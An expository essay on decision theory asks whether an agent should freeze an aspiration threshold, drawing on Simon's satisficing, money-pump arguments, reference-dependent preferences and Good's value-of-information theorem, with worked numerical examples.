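# Freezing an aspiration threshold against new information about what is achievable

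## What an aspiration threshold is and what it means to freeze one

An aspiration threshold is the level of outcome that an agent treats as good enough. A woman selling her house has one if she decides to take the first offer of $15,000 or more and turn down anything less. She can follow this rule without a list of possible buyers. Suppose she learns a week later that a railway station will open nearby and that similar houses now sell for $25,000. If she keeps her threshold at $15,000, she sells to the first buyer who meets it, for much less than she could have got. If she learns instead that the town's main employer is closing and that nobody has paid more than $11,000 since the announcement, keeping the same threshold leaves her waiting for an offer that may never come.

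She could change the figure when the news arrives, but a buyer who would benefit from a lower figure can supply news too. And if her idea of "enough" shifts with whatever she owns, a clever trader may be able to lead her through a series of swaps that leaves her with what she started with and less money. One defence is to freeze the threshold, which means fixing it in advance and keeping it whatever she learns. What protection does this give her, what does she give up for it, and could she get the same protection while giving up less?

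### Simon's seller

The example of the house and the $15,000 comes from the economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Standard theory at the time assumed that people can value every outcome and pick the option with the highest payoff. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. He suggested a much cruder payoff with two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first that scores 1. Simon soon named this satisficing.

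Searching for a good option instead of the best one can save a lot of effort. Simon tried this on two chess positions, looking eight moves ahead for each player. There were roughly 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 to find a good move.

He also anticipated the objection that prices of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. One of his replies was that offers usually arrive in sequence, and the seller may have to answer each before she sees the next. His other reply was that the two-valued payoff can approximate a finer one, in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. That reply makes the threshold a stand-in for the underlying value of the outcomes, which means the threshold can go out of date.

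In symbols, Simon's payoff is a step utility:

$$u(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \ge t \\ 0 & \text{if } x < t \end{cases}$$

where *t* is the threshold. (*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025), which encodes the same function for the proof checker Lean, gives an outcome exactly at the threshold a 0. Simon's seller finds $15,000 acceptable, so here it gets a 1.) An agent with this utility cares only about the chance of reaching *t*.

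*Utility-Probability Duality* shows how closely the right *t* depends on circumstances. It starts with a full utility function and a gamble, then finds the threshold whose step utility gives that gamble the same expected utility. If the payoff is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and utility rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over that range, the gamble's expected utility is 0.5. The matching threshold is 50, which the payoff has a 50% chance of reaching. If the agent then learns that the payoff will lie between 50 and 100, her tastes stay the same, but expected utility rises to 0.75 and the matching threshold rises to 62.5.

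### A moving threshold from the start

Simon meant the level to change. He wrote that it rises as a person finds it easy to discover satisfactory options and falls as she finds it hard. He called this a "vague principle", but it keeps a satisficer whose level is too high from searching forever, because the level falls until some option meets it.

A searcher who finds nothing good enough can also search more widely and leave the aspiration level alone. Simon called an organism that relies on this more "persistent". Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, built both kinds of adjustment into a simulation of managers in an organisation. As the managers' problems became more interdependent, their aspiration levels swung up and down, sometimes below zero, and they searched so hard that they risked destabilising the organisation. Real managers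 may be steadier, but a level that is adjusted to recent results doesn't necessarily settle anywhere useful.

In his appendix, Simon asks how a seller with better information would set her price. Her acceptance price on any day should equal what she expects to get if she doesn't sell that day and acts optimally afterwards. She can calculate this by working backwards from the last day. Suppose she has three days, one offer arrives each day, and $14,000, $15,000 and $16,000 are equally likely. On the last day she accepts any offer, so she expects $15,000. On the second day she should therefore refuse anything below $15,000. Before that day's offer arrives, she expects to get about $15,333, so this is her acceptance price on the first day.

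Her price falls as the deadline approaches, but she could have written down the whole schedule before the first buyer arrived, and no news changes it. From here on, a moving threshold means one that changes with the agent's holdings, results or news, so a schedule like hers doesn't count.

The timetable requires almost complete knowledge of future offers. Simon thought a seller without that knowledge would start with a high price, watch the offers that came in, and adjust her price until she accepted one, without ever calculating a probability. She may be adjusting because she has learned about the market or because she is worn down.

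Search theory gives a partial answer, which van Baal (2026), in *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, reviews from the buyer's side. A buyer who knows the distribution of prices should choose her highest acceptable price *R* before she starts and never change it. She sets it so that

$$\int_0^{R} F(p)\,dp = C$$

where *F*(*p*) is the chance that a seller charges *p* or less, and *C* is the cost of one more search. The left side is the saving she expects from one more quote when she already has a price of *R* in hand. If she doesn't know the distribution, each price she sees is also evidence about the prices she hasn't seen, and her optimal *R* may respond to it.

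Van Baal's own model uses no statistics. Buyers shift their limit towards the lowest price they have seen so far. The model did well in an online experiment with more than 400 people. In van Baal's example, a shopper who meant to pay at most €600 for a refrigerator sees one at €800 and another at €1,000, and ends up paying €720. She may have learned what refrigerators cost, or she may have let two expensive sellers raise her limit. A moving threshold is hard to judge because an observer can't tell which happened. Schmid, in *Satisficing Behavior*, reports that some economists object to shifting preferences because they leave no definite standard of rationality.

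Freezing a threshold gives the chooser a standard, but it may be a bad one. Simon recommended satisficing only where the chooser can set the minimum "reasonably". In *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025), agents try one strategy after another until one yields a reward that meets their threshold. As the threshold increases, their expected reward rises and then falls.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

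A reference point is the level from which an agent counts outcomes as gains or losses. An employee who expected a $5,000 bonus and receives $3,000 may feel that she has lost $2,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes that an aspiration level can serve as a reference point. A person's present wealth can too. But a person's reference point can differ from the threshold at which she stops searching. A shopper who thinks €500 is a fair price may stop looking and buy at €600 because that price meets her threshold, even if she feels that she has overpaid relative to her reference point of €500.

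Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If utility equals money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the gamble is worth nothing.

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts but that leaves her with what she started with and less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps that return him to his original contract. Gustafsson holds the victim's preferences constant throughout, and for a convincing argument he also requires that the victim know the whole set-up in advance. A moving threshold doesn't obviously meet the first condition, since what the agent wants may change between trades. The case against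 moving thresholds therefore needs more than Gustafsson's example, because a conflict between today's preference and last week's doesn't prove that the agent's preferences were contradictory at either time.

The case for freezing a threshold can appeal to diachronic consistency, which means carrying out later the plan one judged best earlier, in the circumstances the plan foresaw. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives an example of failure. On Tuesday someone decides that if she buys whisky in Wednesday's sale, she should leave it until the weekend, however tempted she is. On Wednesday she buys it, feels tempted and drinks it. But consistency applies only to circumstances the plan foresaw. If the house seller's plan took no account of railway stations, she isn't being inconsistent when she reconsiders it because one appears.

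The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if she learns something before she chooses. If one of two envelopes holds $100 and the other is empty, a blind pick is worth $50 on average and a pick after peeking is worth $100, so the peek is worth $50. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility always wants free evidence that might bear on her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that the proof assumes she revises her probabilities in the standard way, by conditioning them on what she learns.

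### Three things an agent can freeze

Good's result sounds like an argument against freezing anything. How much force it has depends on what the agent freezes.

The seller may freeze her attention by no longer reading the local paper and asking her friends not to mention house prices. In this case she is ignoring evidence, and she needs a special reason to turn down free information, such as a well-founded fear of what she would do with it.

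Or she may freeze her course of action, which gives her a frozen plan. She reads the paper and believes it, but she keeps the same agent and the same advertisement even after learning that nobody has seen the advertisement.

If the seller freezes her threshold at $15,000, she can still change how she tries to reach it. She can repaint the house, advertise in the next town or wait for spring. New evidence can guide these choices, but it cannot change the amount that counts as success. Whether that is a fault depends on why she chose the figure. If she needs $15,000 to clear a debt, the news that houses now sell for $25,000 does not change what she owes, though she may want the extra money for other reasons. If she chose $15,000 because it seemed to be about what the house was worth, the same news removes her reason for the figure, and keeping it starts to look stubborn.

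A person can freeze their actions and still take in new information, as Homer's Odysseus did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells it, he wanted to hear the Sirens but feared that their song would lure him into danger, so he had his companions tie him to the mast and told them to resist his attempts to get free. His crew had wax in their ears as they rowed past, so they couldn't hear the song.

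### "At least 100" can mean several things

A threshold of 100 also needs a rule for options whose results are uncertain. Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a draft for the RAND Corporation, listed three. The chooser can require every possible outcome to reach the level, or require the average to reach it, or put a cap on the chance of falling short. These rules disagree even in simple cases:

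| Option | Average | Chance of at least 100 | Every outcome reaches 100 | Average reaches 100 | At most a 10% chance of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| Even chance of 0 or 220 | 110 | 50% | no | yes | no |
| 90% chance of 101, otherwise 0 | 90.9 | 90% | no | no | yes |

"End with at least 100" is a threshold on outcomes. Combined with expected utility, it becomes the step utility, and the agent picks whatever gives her the best chance of reaching 100. Her behavior can change a great deal while the threshold stays fixed. If she holds 60, she may take a bet at terrible odds, because ending with 60 is worth no more to her than ending with nothing. Once she has 100, she refuses every bet that could take her below it.

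"Choose anything worth at least 100 on average" is a threshold on expected value. It permits every option that meets it and doesn't rank them, so an agent who holds something worth 150 can swap it for something worth 101 without violating the threshold. New information about the odds can move an option above or below the threshold without changing the threshold itself.

In the expected-value version, an agent with many choices to make can have more than one threshold. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives an algorithm for an agent that may start with the goal of an expected total of at least *e*. To meet that initial aspiration, the algorithm adjusts the targets for later steps. At each step it shifts the target range to fit the action it is considering, and narrows that range if necessary. Anyone who proposes to freeze such an agent's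 threshold therefore has to specify whether they mean the initial aspiration or the later targets.

As with the house, the reason for the threshold matters. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes an animal that must find food about every other day to survive, and so looks for a feeding ground where it succeeds at least half the time. This threshold of 0.5 comes from the animal's need for food, so it stays correct however rich the grounds turn out to be. The same paper describes a threshold halfway between the success rates of the best and second-best options, so that satisficing selects the best one. With rates of 0.7 and 0.5, that threshold is 0.6. If the rates later prove to be 0.9 and 0.7, both grounds meet the old threshold, and an animal that keeps using it may settle permanently at the worse one.

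## How a moving threshold is exploited and what freezing prevents

The animal at the feeding grounds can lose out because its threshold is fixed, but an agent with a moving threshold can also lose out to a trader who knows what moves it.

### A pump on a sum of money

Suppose an agent ranks options by their chance of reaching her threshold. When she holds a sure sum, she takes it for granted and wants at least 95. When she holds a gamble, she worries about ending up with nothing and would be satisfied with 45. She starts with a sure 50. A trader offers to swap it for an even chance of 100 or 0, and later offers to swap it back, charging 1 each time. The gamble is played only after the trading ends.

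| Swap | She holds | Her threshold | Chance of reaching it if she refuses | Chance if she accepts | She then holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a sure 50 | 95 | 0% | 50% | 99 or −1 |
| 2 | 99 or −1 | 45 | 50% | 100% | a sure 48 |
| 3 | a sure 48 | 95 | 0% | 50% | 97 or −3 |
| 4 | 97 or −3 | 45 | 50% | 100% | a sure 46 |

Two rounds have cost her 4, and every swap was an improvement by the threshold she had when she made it. With these numbers the pump stops after one more swap. She would pay for a fifth, which gives her 95 or −5, but would then refuse to go back to a sure 44, because 44 is below 45. If both thresholds dropped by 1 with each fee, she would keep trading until her money ran out.

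If her threshold is frozen at 45, she never trades, because her sure 50 is certain to reach it. If it is frozen at 95, she buys the gamble once and keeps it, since a sure 48 has no chance of reaching 95. Either way, the trader can't move her from the sure 50 to the gamble and then back to a sure 48.

But the trader needs more than a threshold that moves. Suppose the two figures are the other way round, so that she wants 45 while she holds a sure sum and 95 while she holds a gamble. Her threshold still depends on her holdings, but now she keeps whatever she has. The sure 50 is certain to reach 45, and once she has the gamble, it's the only option with any chance of reaching 95. The pump works only if the threshold moves against the thing she has just acquired. (It also has to move back again, so a threshold that could only rise or only fall would break the circle.)

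### Three bundles in a circle

Those thresholds were convenient numbers, but *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) found a similar circle in a prominent theory of how people choose, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In that theory, people judge goods relative to a reference point. If that point moves with a person's holdings, it can reorder her options much as a moving threshold does.

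It can also move fast. Munro and Sugden cite an experiment in which the economist Jack Knetsch gave some people mugs and others chocolate bars. When he offered a swap a few minutes later, people tended to prefer whichever they had.

In the simplest version of the theory, the value of a bundle *x* seen from a reference point *r* is

$$u(x, r) = \sum_i v_i(x_i - r_i)$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* gives the value of gaining or losing some amount of good *i*. Munro and Sugden use these values:

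| Change in amount | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | −14 | −13 | 12 | 13 |
| Good 2 | −18 | −10 | 9 | 17 |

A consumer starts with the bundle (1, 3), meaning one unit of good 1 and three of good 2. Swapping this for (2, 2) is worth 12 − 10 = 2 to her. Once she is used to (2, 2), swapping it for (3, 1) is worth another 2. From (3, 1), going back to (1, 3) is worth 17 − 14 = 3. She gains at every step, so she would pay a small fee each time, and she ends up with the bundle she started with.

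The numbers follow Tversky and Kahneman's assumptions that losses hurt more than equal gains please, and that the second unit lost hurts less than the first. Because of the second assumption, her trades can bring her back to where she started. On the way out, she gives up good 2 one unit at a time and feels a loss of 10 each time. On the way back, she gives up two units of good 1 at once, and the second adds only 1 to the pain of losing the first.

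If she freezes her reference point, the circle disappears:

| Reference point frozen at | Value of (1, 3) | Value of (2, 2) | Value of (3, 1) | Where she stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | −5 | (2, 2) |
| (2, 2) | −4 | 0 | 2 | (3, 1) |
| (3, 1) | 3 | −4 | 0 | (1, 3) |

Each row is a consistent ranking, so if a trader keeps offering her the same three swaps, she stops once she holds the top bundle in that row. But every bundle is at the top of one row and the bottom of another, so which one she ends up with depends entirely on when she froze her threshold.

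The same goes for the agent with the sure 50. If she freezes her threshold before the first swap, it stays at 95 and she ends up with the gamble. If she freezes it just after, it stays at 45, and she pays to go back and keeps a sure 48. A trader who knows she is about to freeze it could profit by choosing what she holds at that moment. Consistency doesn't determine which threshold she should keep, so she needs some other reason to choose one, such as a bill for 45.

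### What foresight can do

Both victims described so far consider only the swap being offered. Munro and Sugden assume this explicitly and cite some experimental evidence that people fail to predict how their preferences will change with their holdings.

A consumer who did predict it would be harder to exploit. Suppose she starts with (1, 3) and knows that the trader will offer the three swaps in order and stop if she refuses one. She can see that if she takes the second swap, to (3, 1), she will then pay to return to (1, 3). When she holds (2, 2), she values a return to (1, 3) at −4, so she will refuse the second swap. She therefore takes the first, keeps (2, 2), and pays one fee for something she wanted.

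Gustafsson's money pump works even on people with foresight, provided their preferences are cyclic. The victim holds A, and she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The trader first asks for a fee to make no offers. If she refuses, he will offer B for A, and if she refuses that, C for A. She knows she would accept C at the last step, so she would take B when it was offered, and she pays the fee now because she prefers keeping A to ending up with B. But she holds A while she considers each offer. If her preferences change only with her holdings, they stay the same throughout the offers, and while she holds A they form an ordinary ranking without a cycle. So this pump doesn't work on Munro and Sugden's consumer, and the case against moving thresholds is weaker than the case against cyclic preferences.

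But foresight can also keep the consumer from making a swap she wants. Suppose the trader will offer only the first two swaps. The consumer knows that once she has (2, 2) she will trade it for (3, 1), which is worth −5 from her current reference point. So she refuses the first swap and stays at (1, 3), even though she would prefer (2, 2). If her reference point were frozen at (1, 3), she could take (2, 2) and trust herself to keep it.

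### Thresholds that move without going in circles

Munro and Sugden let the reference point follow the consumer's holdings instead of freezing it, and they directly rule out trading in circles. Their acyclicity condition requires that if a consumer willingly swaps her way from *x* to *y*, with each new holding serving as the next reference point, she does not strictly prefer *x* once she holds *y*. At any one reference point, her preferences are those of a textbook consumer.

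They think this is psychologically plausible because reference points usually make people reluctant to give up what they have, and every step of a cycle requires them to give it up. The agent with the reversed thresholds, who kept whatever she held, satisfies the condition.

One way to satisfy it is to drop the assumption that further losses hurt less. Suppose each *v<sub>i</sub>* is strictly concave, so that each extra unit gained adds less and each extra unit lost hurts more. Let *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d<sub>m</sub>* be the changes in one good over a series of swaps that ends where it began. They add up to zero, so concavity gives

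$$v(d_1) + \dots + v(d_m) \le m\,v\!\left(\frac{d_1 + \dots + d_m}{m}\right) = m\,v(0) = 0$$

with equality only if every change is zero. Adding this up over all the goods, the full circle has a negative total value, so it must contain at least one swap that she would refuse. In the example above the total was 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. If losing two units of good 1 were worth −27 instead of −14, the swap back to (1, 3) would be worth −10, and she would stop at (3, 1). Munro and Sugden point out that the assumption of shrinking pain isn't needed to explain the shopping behavior that economists have observed.

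They also construct preferences in which a fixed long-run ranking lies behind the shifting short-run ones. The consumer is less willing to substitute one good for another in the short run than in the long run, so any swap she accepts leaves her at least as well off by the long-run ranking. A series of such improvements can't bring her back to the start.

Munro and Sugden call a bundle a "reflexive optimum" if it is the best one available when it is itself the reference point. They prove that, under their conditions, a consumer whose reference point keeps moving gets ever closer to the set of such bundles, provided she keeps taking a reasonable share of the gains on offer. There may be several, so her starting point can still affect where she ends up. The circle of three has no reflexive optimum, so she never settles.

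Freezing is therefore enough to stop this kind of pump, but it isn't necessary. Keeping a fixed number is easier than having acyclic preferences, because an agent can do it just by deciding to. She can, however, check a rule for moving her threshold before she adopts it. *Reference Dependence and Random Attention* (2021) describes a test from earlier work: if someone chooses an option over the status quo, it must be her only choice from the same menu once it becomes the status quo. The agent who wants 95 and then 45 fails this test at her second swap.

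A person who can't be money-pumped may still regret her choices. In *Anchored preference relations*, Sagi (2006) considers a condition meant to rule out cases where a person picks one of two prospects, gets used to it, and then wishes she had picked the other. Many theories violate this condition, including Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory. So does any theory in which people always want a little more of something and all indifference surfaces are smooth. Munro and Sugden's construction with the long-run ranking has smooth indifference surfaces, so its consumer can regret her choices even though nobody can money-pump her.

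### Losses that freezing doesn't stop

In the examples so far, the threshold or reference point was the only source of trouble. Some preferences go in circles without any help from it. Imagine a tenant who compares flats on rent, size and distance from work, and prefers whichever of two flats wins on at least two counts:

| | Rent | Size | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | best | middle | worst |
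| Flat B | middle | worst | best |
| Flat C | worst | best | middle |

A renter who compares three flats by a kind of majority rule prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Gustafsson lists this kind of rule among the sources of cyclic preferences. Even if she froze the most she will pay in rent, her preferences would still be cyclic as long as all three flats were below that limit.

Other money pumps exploit breaches of the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two prospects shouldn't change when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Suppose an agent has frozen her threshold at 95. She picks the option with the highest average payoff among those with at most a 10% chance of falling short of the threshold. She has a sure 100. For a fee of 1, a trader offers to swap it for a ticket that depends on a coin toss. The ticket pays 100 on tails, but on heads it becomes a gamble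 with an 80% chance of 200 and a 20% chance of nothing.

Before the toss, the ticket has a 10% chance of paying nothing and an average payout of 130, so she buys it. If the coin lands heads, her chance of getting nothing rises to 20%. That breaks her rule, so she pays another 1 to swap the gamble for a sure 100. She ends up with 98 or 99 when she could have kept 100, even though her threshold never moved.

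Armstrong's *Money pumping* calls this a weak pump. The agent ends up where she would have been without trading, minus the fees, but a lottery has been settled, so the trader needs a new lottery to repeat the pump. A strong pump returns the agent to exactly her original position, so the trader can repeat it immediately. Armstrong shows that, given the other standard axioms, transitive preferences rule out strong pumps and independence rules out weak ones.

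Foresight doesn't protect the agent here. Suppose she owns the ticket and knows that the trader will come back if the coin lands heads. She foresees that she would then swap the gamble for a sure 100, so her ticket is in effect worth about 100. She prefers the original ticket, which averages 130, so she pays the trader 1 to stay away and thus pays to keep a ticket she already owned. Gustafsson uses a set-up of this form to argue against violating independence.

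Freezing the threshold removes one source of such breaches of independence. In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), independence holds when mixing two prospects with a third leaves the reference point unchanged and turns no gain into a loss or loss into a gain. Independence may fail when mixing moves the reference point.

An agent who cares only about her chance of reaching a frozen threshold avoids both problems, because she maximises expected utility with a step utility function. But she is indifferent between all amounts that meet the threshold. If she has 1,000, needs 45, and accepts any trade that leaves her with at least that much, a trader can repeatedly ask for 1 until he has taken 955, without needing a cycle of trades. The frozen threshold protects her last 45, which a threshold that fell with her wealth wouldn't do. To protect the rest, she needs a second rule, such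 as taking the larger sum whenever two options are equally likely to reach the threshold.

A gambler can also ruin himself without a trader to exploit him. Ebert and Strack, in *Until the Bitter End*, study gamblers who give too much weight to unlikely outcomes and don't foresee their own changes of mind. Such a gambler plans to stop if he loses a little more and to carry on if he wins. The plan attracts him because it offers a small chance of a large gain. After the small loss, he makes a new plan of the same kind and keeps playing. If the odds are against him, as in a casino, he plays until he is bankrupt.

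The result holds only if he overweights small chances enough to overcome his dislike of losses, and suitable bets are always available. It holds for any reference point, so freezing his reference point wouldn't help.

### Does anyone get pumped?

Munro and Sugden know of no evidence that consumers go through cycles like the one above, and they consider it a weakness of Tversky and Kahneman's theory that it allows such cycles. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes months of looking for cases without finding a convincing one. Overdraft fees and the exploitation of addicts came close, but they looked like swindles or personal failings, whereas each step of a money pump should feel like a good deal.

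Readers of the post suggested habitual gamblers as an example of people being money-pumped, but others replied that gamblers may simply be paying for excitement. One reader knew of a man who would buy a games console, realise he couldn't pay his rent, sell the console at a loss, and do much the same a few months later. His trades at least form a cycle, though another reader blamed bad budgeting. Money pumps may be rare because they are too hard to set up, because they earn too little per trade, or because people notice after a round or two and stop.

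People can be open to exploitation even if nobody exploits them. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) measures this from records of what a consumer bought and at what prices. A trader could have sold her each period's purchases and bought from her the purchases of some other period, earning

$$MP_\sigma = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p^t \cdot (x^t - x^{\sigma(t)})$$

where *p<sup>t</sup>* and *x<sup>t</sup>* are the prices and purchases in period *t*, and *σ* reshuffles the periods. Suppose she buys one bag of coffee when it costs €2 and two bags when it costs €3. The trader could have bought a bag from her in the cheap week and sold it back in the expensive one, making €1. The figure doesn't prove that she was confused, since she may have had guests in the second week.

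Gustafsson argues that the shortage of real cases doesn't matter, because money-pump arguments concern the structure of a person's preferences and what those preferences would commit her to if she were offered the trades. Whether she is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet, and paying even a tiny amount for something she could have kept for free is enough to reveal the fault in her preferences.

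That is a good answer to the question of whether her preferences are rational. It is less help to someone deciding whether to freeze a threshold, who has to weigh the drawbacks of freezing against a loss that may never happen. A money pump poses little risk to a woman who sells one house in her life, and much more to an agent who trades all day with strangers who can study how her threshold moves.

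## What an agent with a frozen threshold still learns from evidence

The seller of a single house may care less about money pumps than about what she loses by freezing her threshold. Even if she has settled on $15,000 and will keep to it whatever happens, she still has good reason to keep learning from sources like the local paper, though some of what she finds there will be worth less to her than it should be.

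### Choosing the best chance of success

Suppose the seller can choose among several actions, and action *a* leads to an uncertain outcome *X<sub>a</sub>*. With a step utility and a threshold of *t*, her expected utility is simply her chance of success:

$$E[u(X_a)] = 1 \cdot P(X_a \ge t) + 0 \cdot P(X_a < t) = P(X_a \ge t)$$

She therefore chooses the action with the highest *P*(*X<sub>a</sub>* ≥ *t*). *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) starts from the same rule. Unlike Simon's satisficer, she compares all her options before she chooses. She is an expected-utility maximiser with an unusual utility function, so anything true of all expected-utility maximisers is true of her.

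This holds only if her threshold applies to outcomes. An agent who accepts any option worth at least 100 on average isn't maximising anything, and she has different problems.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Suppose a man is thinking of betting on a horse. He can work out its chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct, each relative to its own evidence. It seems obvious that the man should rely on the second figure, but this view doesn't explain why.

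Good's 1967 theorem implies that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility.

The proof is short. Let the possible results of the observation be *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>n</sub>*. If the agent looks first, she can choose the best action for each result, so she expects

$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_{k} P(e_k)\, \max_a E[u(X_a) \mid e_k]$$

If she chooses now, she has to take the same action whatever the result would have been:

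$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_{k} P(e_k)\, E[u(X_a) \mid e_k]$$

After any result, she can still choose *b*, the action she would choose now, so the best action is at least as good as *b*. Every term in the first sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term for *b*, so *V*<sub>look</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>now</sub>. The two values are equal only if *b* would still be a best choice after every result she might see.

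The proof holds for a *u* of any shape, including the step utility. It requires that the act of looking neither lowers the agent's utility nor changes how well any action would work, and that she trusts herself to respond sensibly to what she sees.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back well before Good. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a two-page note that Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave his own proof in 1954.

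Torsell also reports the objection to Good's note that Ayer's puzzle was about using the evidence one already has, while the theorem seems to cover only gathering more. Good replied that consulting one's records is itself an observation, and usually takes little effort. If the seller has a list of recent sale prices in a drawer, the theorem gives her a reason to read it.

### Where to advertise

Suppose she needs $15,000 and can afford one advertisement, either in the city paper or in the town paper. The town will soon get either a railway station or a factory, and she considers them equally likely. A station would attract commuters, who read the city paper. A factory would attract workers, who read the town paper. Her chances of getting $15,000 are as follows:

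| Advertisement | If the station comes | If the factory comes | If she doesn't know which |
|---|---|---|---|
| City paper | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Town paper | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Without any news, she advertises in the city and has a 50% chance of success. If she can find out first which project is coming, she advertises in the city for the station and in the town for the factory. Her chance of success rises to

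$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.8$$

The news changes only where she advertises, and that is enough to raise her chance of success by 30 percentage points.

Less reliable evidence also helps if it is reliable enough to change her choice. A rumour that is right 80% of the time, whichever project is coming, would raise her chance to 0.67. A rumour that is right only 53% of the time would be worthless, because she would do slightly better to advertise in the city even after hearing that the factory was coming. Good's two quantities are equal in this case.

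If she had frozen her plan to advertise in the city, no news would change what she did, just as the 53% rumour would not. Even if she learned for certain that the factory was coming, she would still buy the city advertisement, with a 10% chance of success. Someone who accused her of ignoring evidence would then be right, at least about her actions.

### News that is worth nothing to her

Suppose an agent has a threshold of 100 and two options. Option A pays 100 for certain, while option B is equally likely to pay 1,000 or nothing. Before she chooses, she can find out what B will pay.

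If she valued money in proportion to its amount, she would want to know. Without the information she would take B, which is worth 500 on average. With it, she would take B when it pays 1,000 and A when B pays nothing, which gives her an average of

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000 + 0.5 \times 100 = 550$$

So the information would be worth 50 to her. But with a frozen threshold of 100, she already has an option that is certain to succeed, and nothing she could learn about B would improve on that. Simon noticed that, with his two-valued payoff, a chooser who has found an option that is sure to be satisfactory can be certain that more information won't lead him to a better choice. He counted this as an advantage, since it saves the chooser a lot of investigation.

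Good's theorem holds here as well, but the gain from looking is zero, so the agent has lost nothing by her own standard. She loses only when outcomes are measured by their underlying value. If 100 was only a stand-in for that value, she is settling for 100 when she could have looked first and averaged 550. B was already worth 400 more than A on average before anyone looked, so only 50 of the 450 difference comes from the information.

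If she broke ties in favour of the larger sum, she would look if looking were free, and take the 1,000 if it was there. But she wouldn't pay a penny to look if it came out of her winnings, because she would end up with 99.99 if B turned out to pay nothing. Someone who valued money in proportion to the amount would pay up to 50.

If she freezes the threshold higher, at 500, she chooses B, as she should if she values money in proportion to its amount. But if she learns that B will pay nothing, neither option can reach 500, and her step utility gives her no reason to prefer 100 to nothing. Without the tie-breaking rule, the information is again worth nothing to her, since her chance of success is 50% with or without it.

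*Normative target-based decision making* (Abbas and Matheson, 2005) introduces the "aspiration equivalent", a target that brings this kind of choice into line with expected utility. In this example, no single target can do that both before and after the news. The target has to be above 100 for her to choose B beforehand, but at most 100 for her to prefer A once she knows B will pay nothing.

### The size of the loss in a firm

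In *Optimizing Fixed Targets in Organizations Through Simulation*, Hupman and Abbas (2014) measure this kind of loss in a firm. The firm gives a manager a fixed target, and the manager picks the project with the best chance of meeting it. The "value gap" is how much more the firm's favourite project is worth to the firm than the manager's choice.

In Hupman and Abbas's simplest case, the firm cares only about average profit, and the manager chooses between two projects. Each project's profit follows a bell curve whose mean and variance each lie between 0 and 1. They simulated 10,000 decisions at each target and found that the gap was smallest when the target was 0.5, the midpoint of the range of possible means.

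Low targets make the manager too cautious. Suppose the target is 0 and one project has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The first has a 99.9% chance of meeting the target and the second about 90%, so the manager picks the first, and the firm earns 0.6 less on average than it would from the second.

The loss grows with the number of projects. With a target of 0, the average gap was about 0.05 for two projects and more than 0.25 for twenty. On a scale from $0 to $50 million, the gap rises from about $2.5 million to more than $12.5 million. A larger set of projects is more likely to include one with a high mean and a low variance, but the manager looks for it only if the target is high. So if a firm freezes a low target and then discovers many more projects, the loss from keeping that target increases. The manager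 still uses the new information, but only to make meeting the target more certain.

An agent with a frozen threshold still responds to any evidence about how to reach it, but she ignores evidence about how much more she could have. The charge of ignoring evidence is therefore only partly true of her, though it is true of an agent with a frozen plan.

### When the threshold is uncertain

The neglect comes from treating one exact figure as the whole difference between success and failure. Suppose instead that the agent owes a bill but doesn't yet know how large it is. Her threshold is now an uncertain quantity *T*, and an outcome *x* is worth the chance that it will cover the bill:

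$$U(x) = P(T \le x)$$

If *T* is independent of what her options pay, then her chance of success with an option *X* is

$$P(X \ge T) = \sum_x P(T \le x)\,P(X = x) = \sum_x U(x)\,P(X = x) = E[U(X)]$$

So she maximises expected utility again, but if *T* is spread smoothly over a range of values, her utility rises smoothly instead of in a single jump. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) show the converse in *Expected Utility Without Utility*. A utility function that never falls as outcomes improve can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and under mild conditions it then has the properties of a probability distribution for *T*. Bordley and LiCalzi prove a similar result for Savage's theory. If an agent obeys his axioms, nobody can tell from her choices whether she is maximising expected utility or her chance of meeting an uncertain target.

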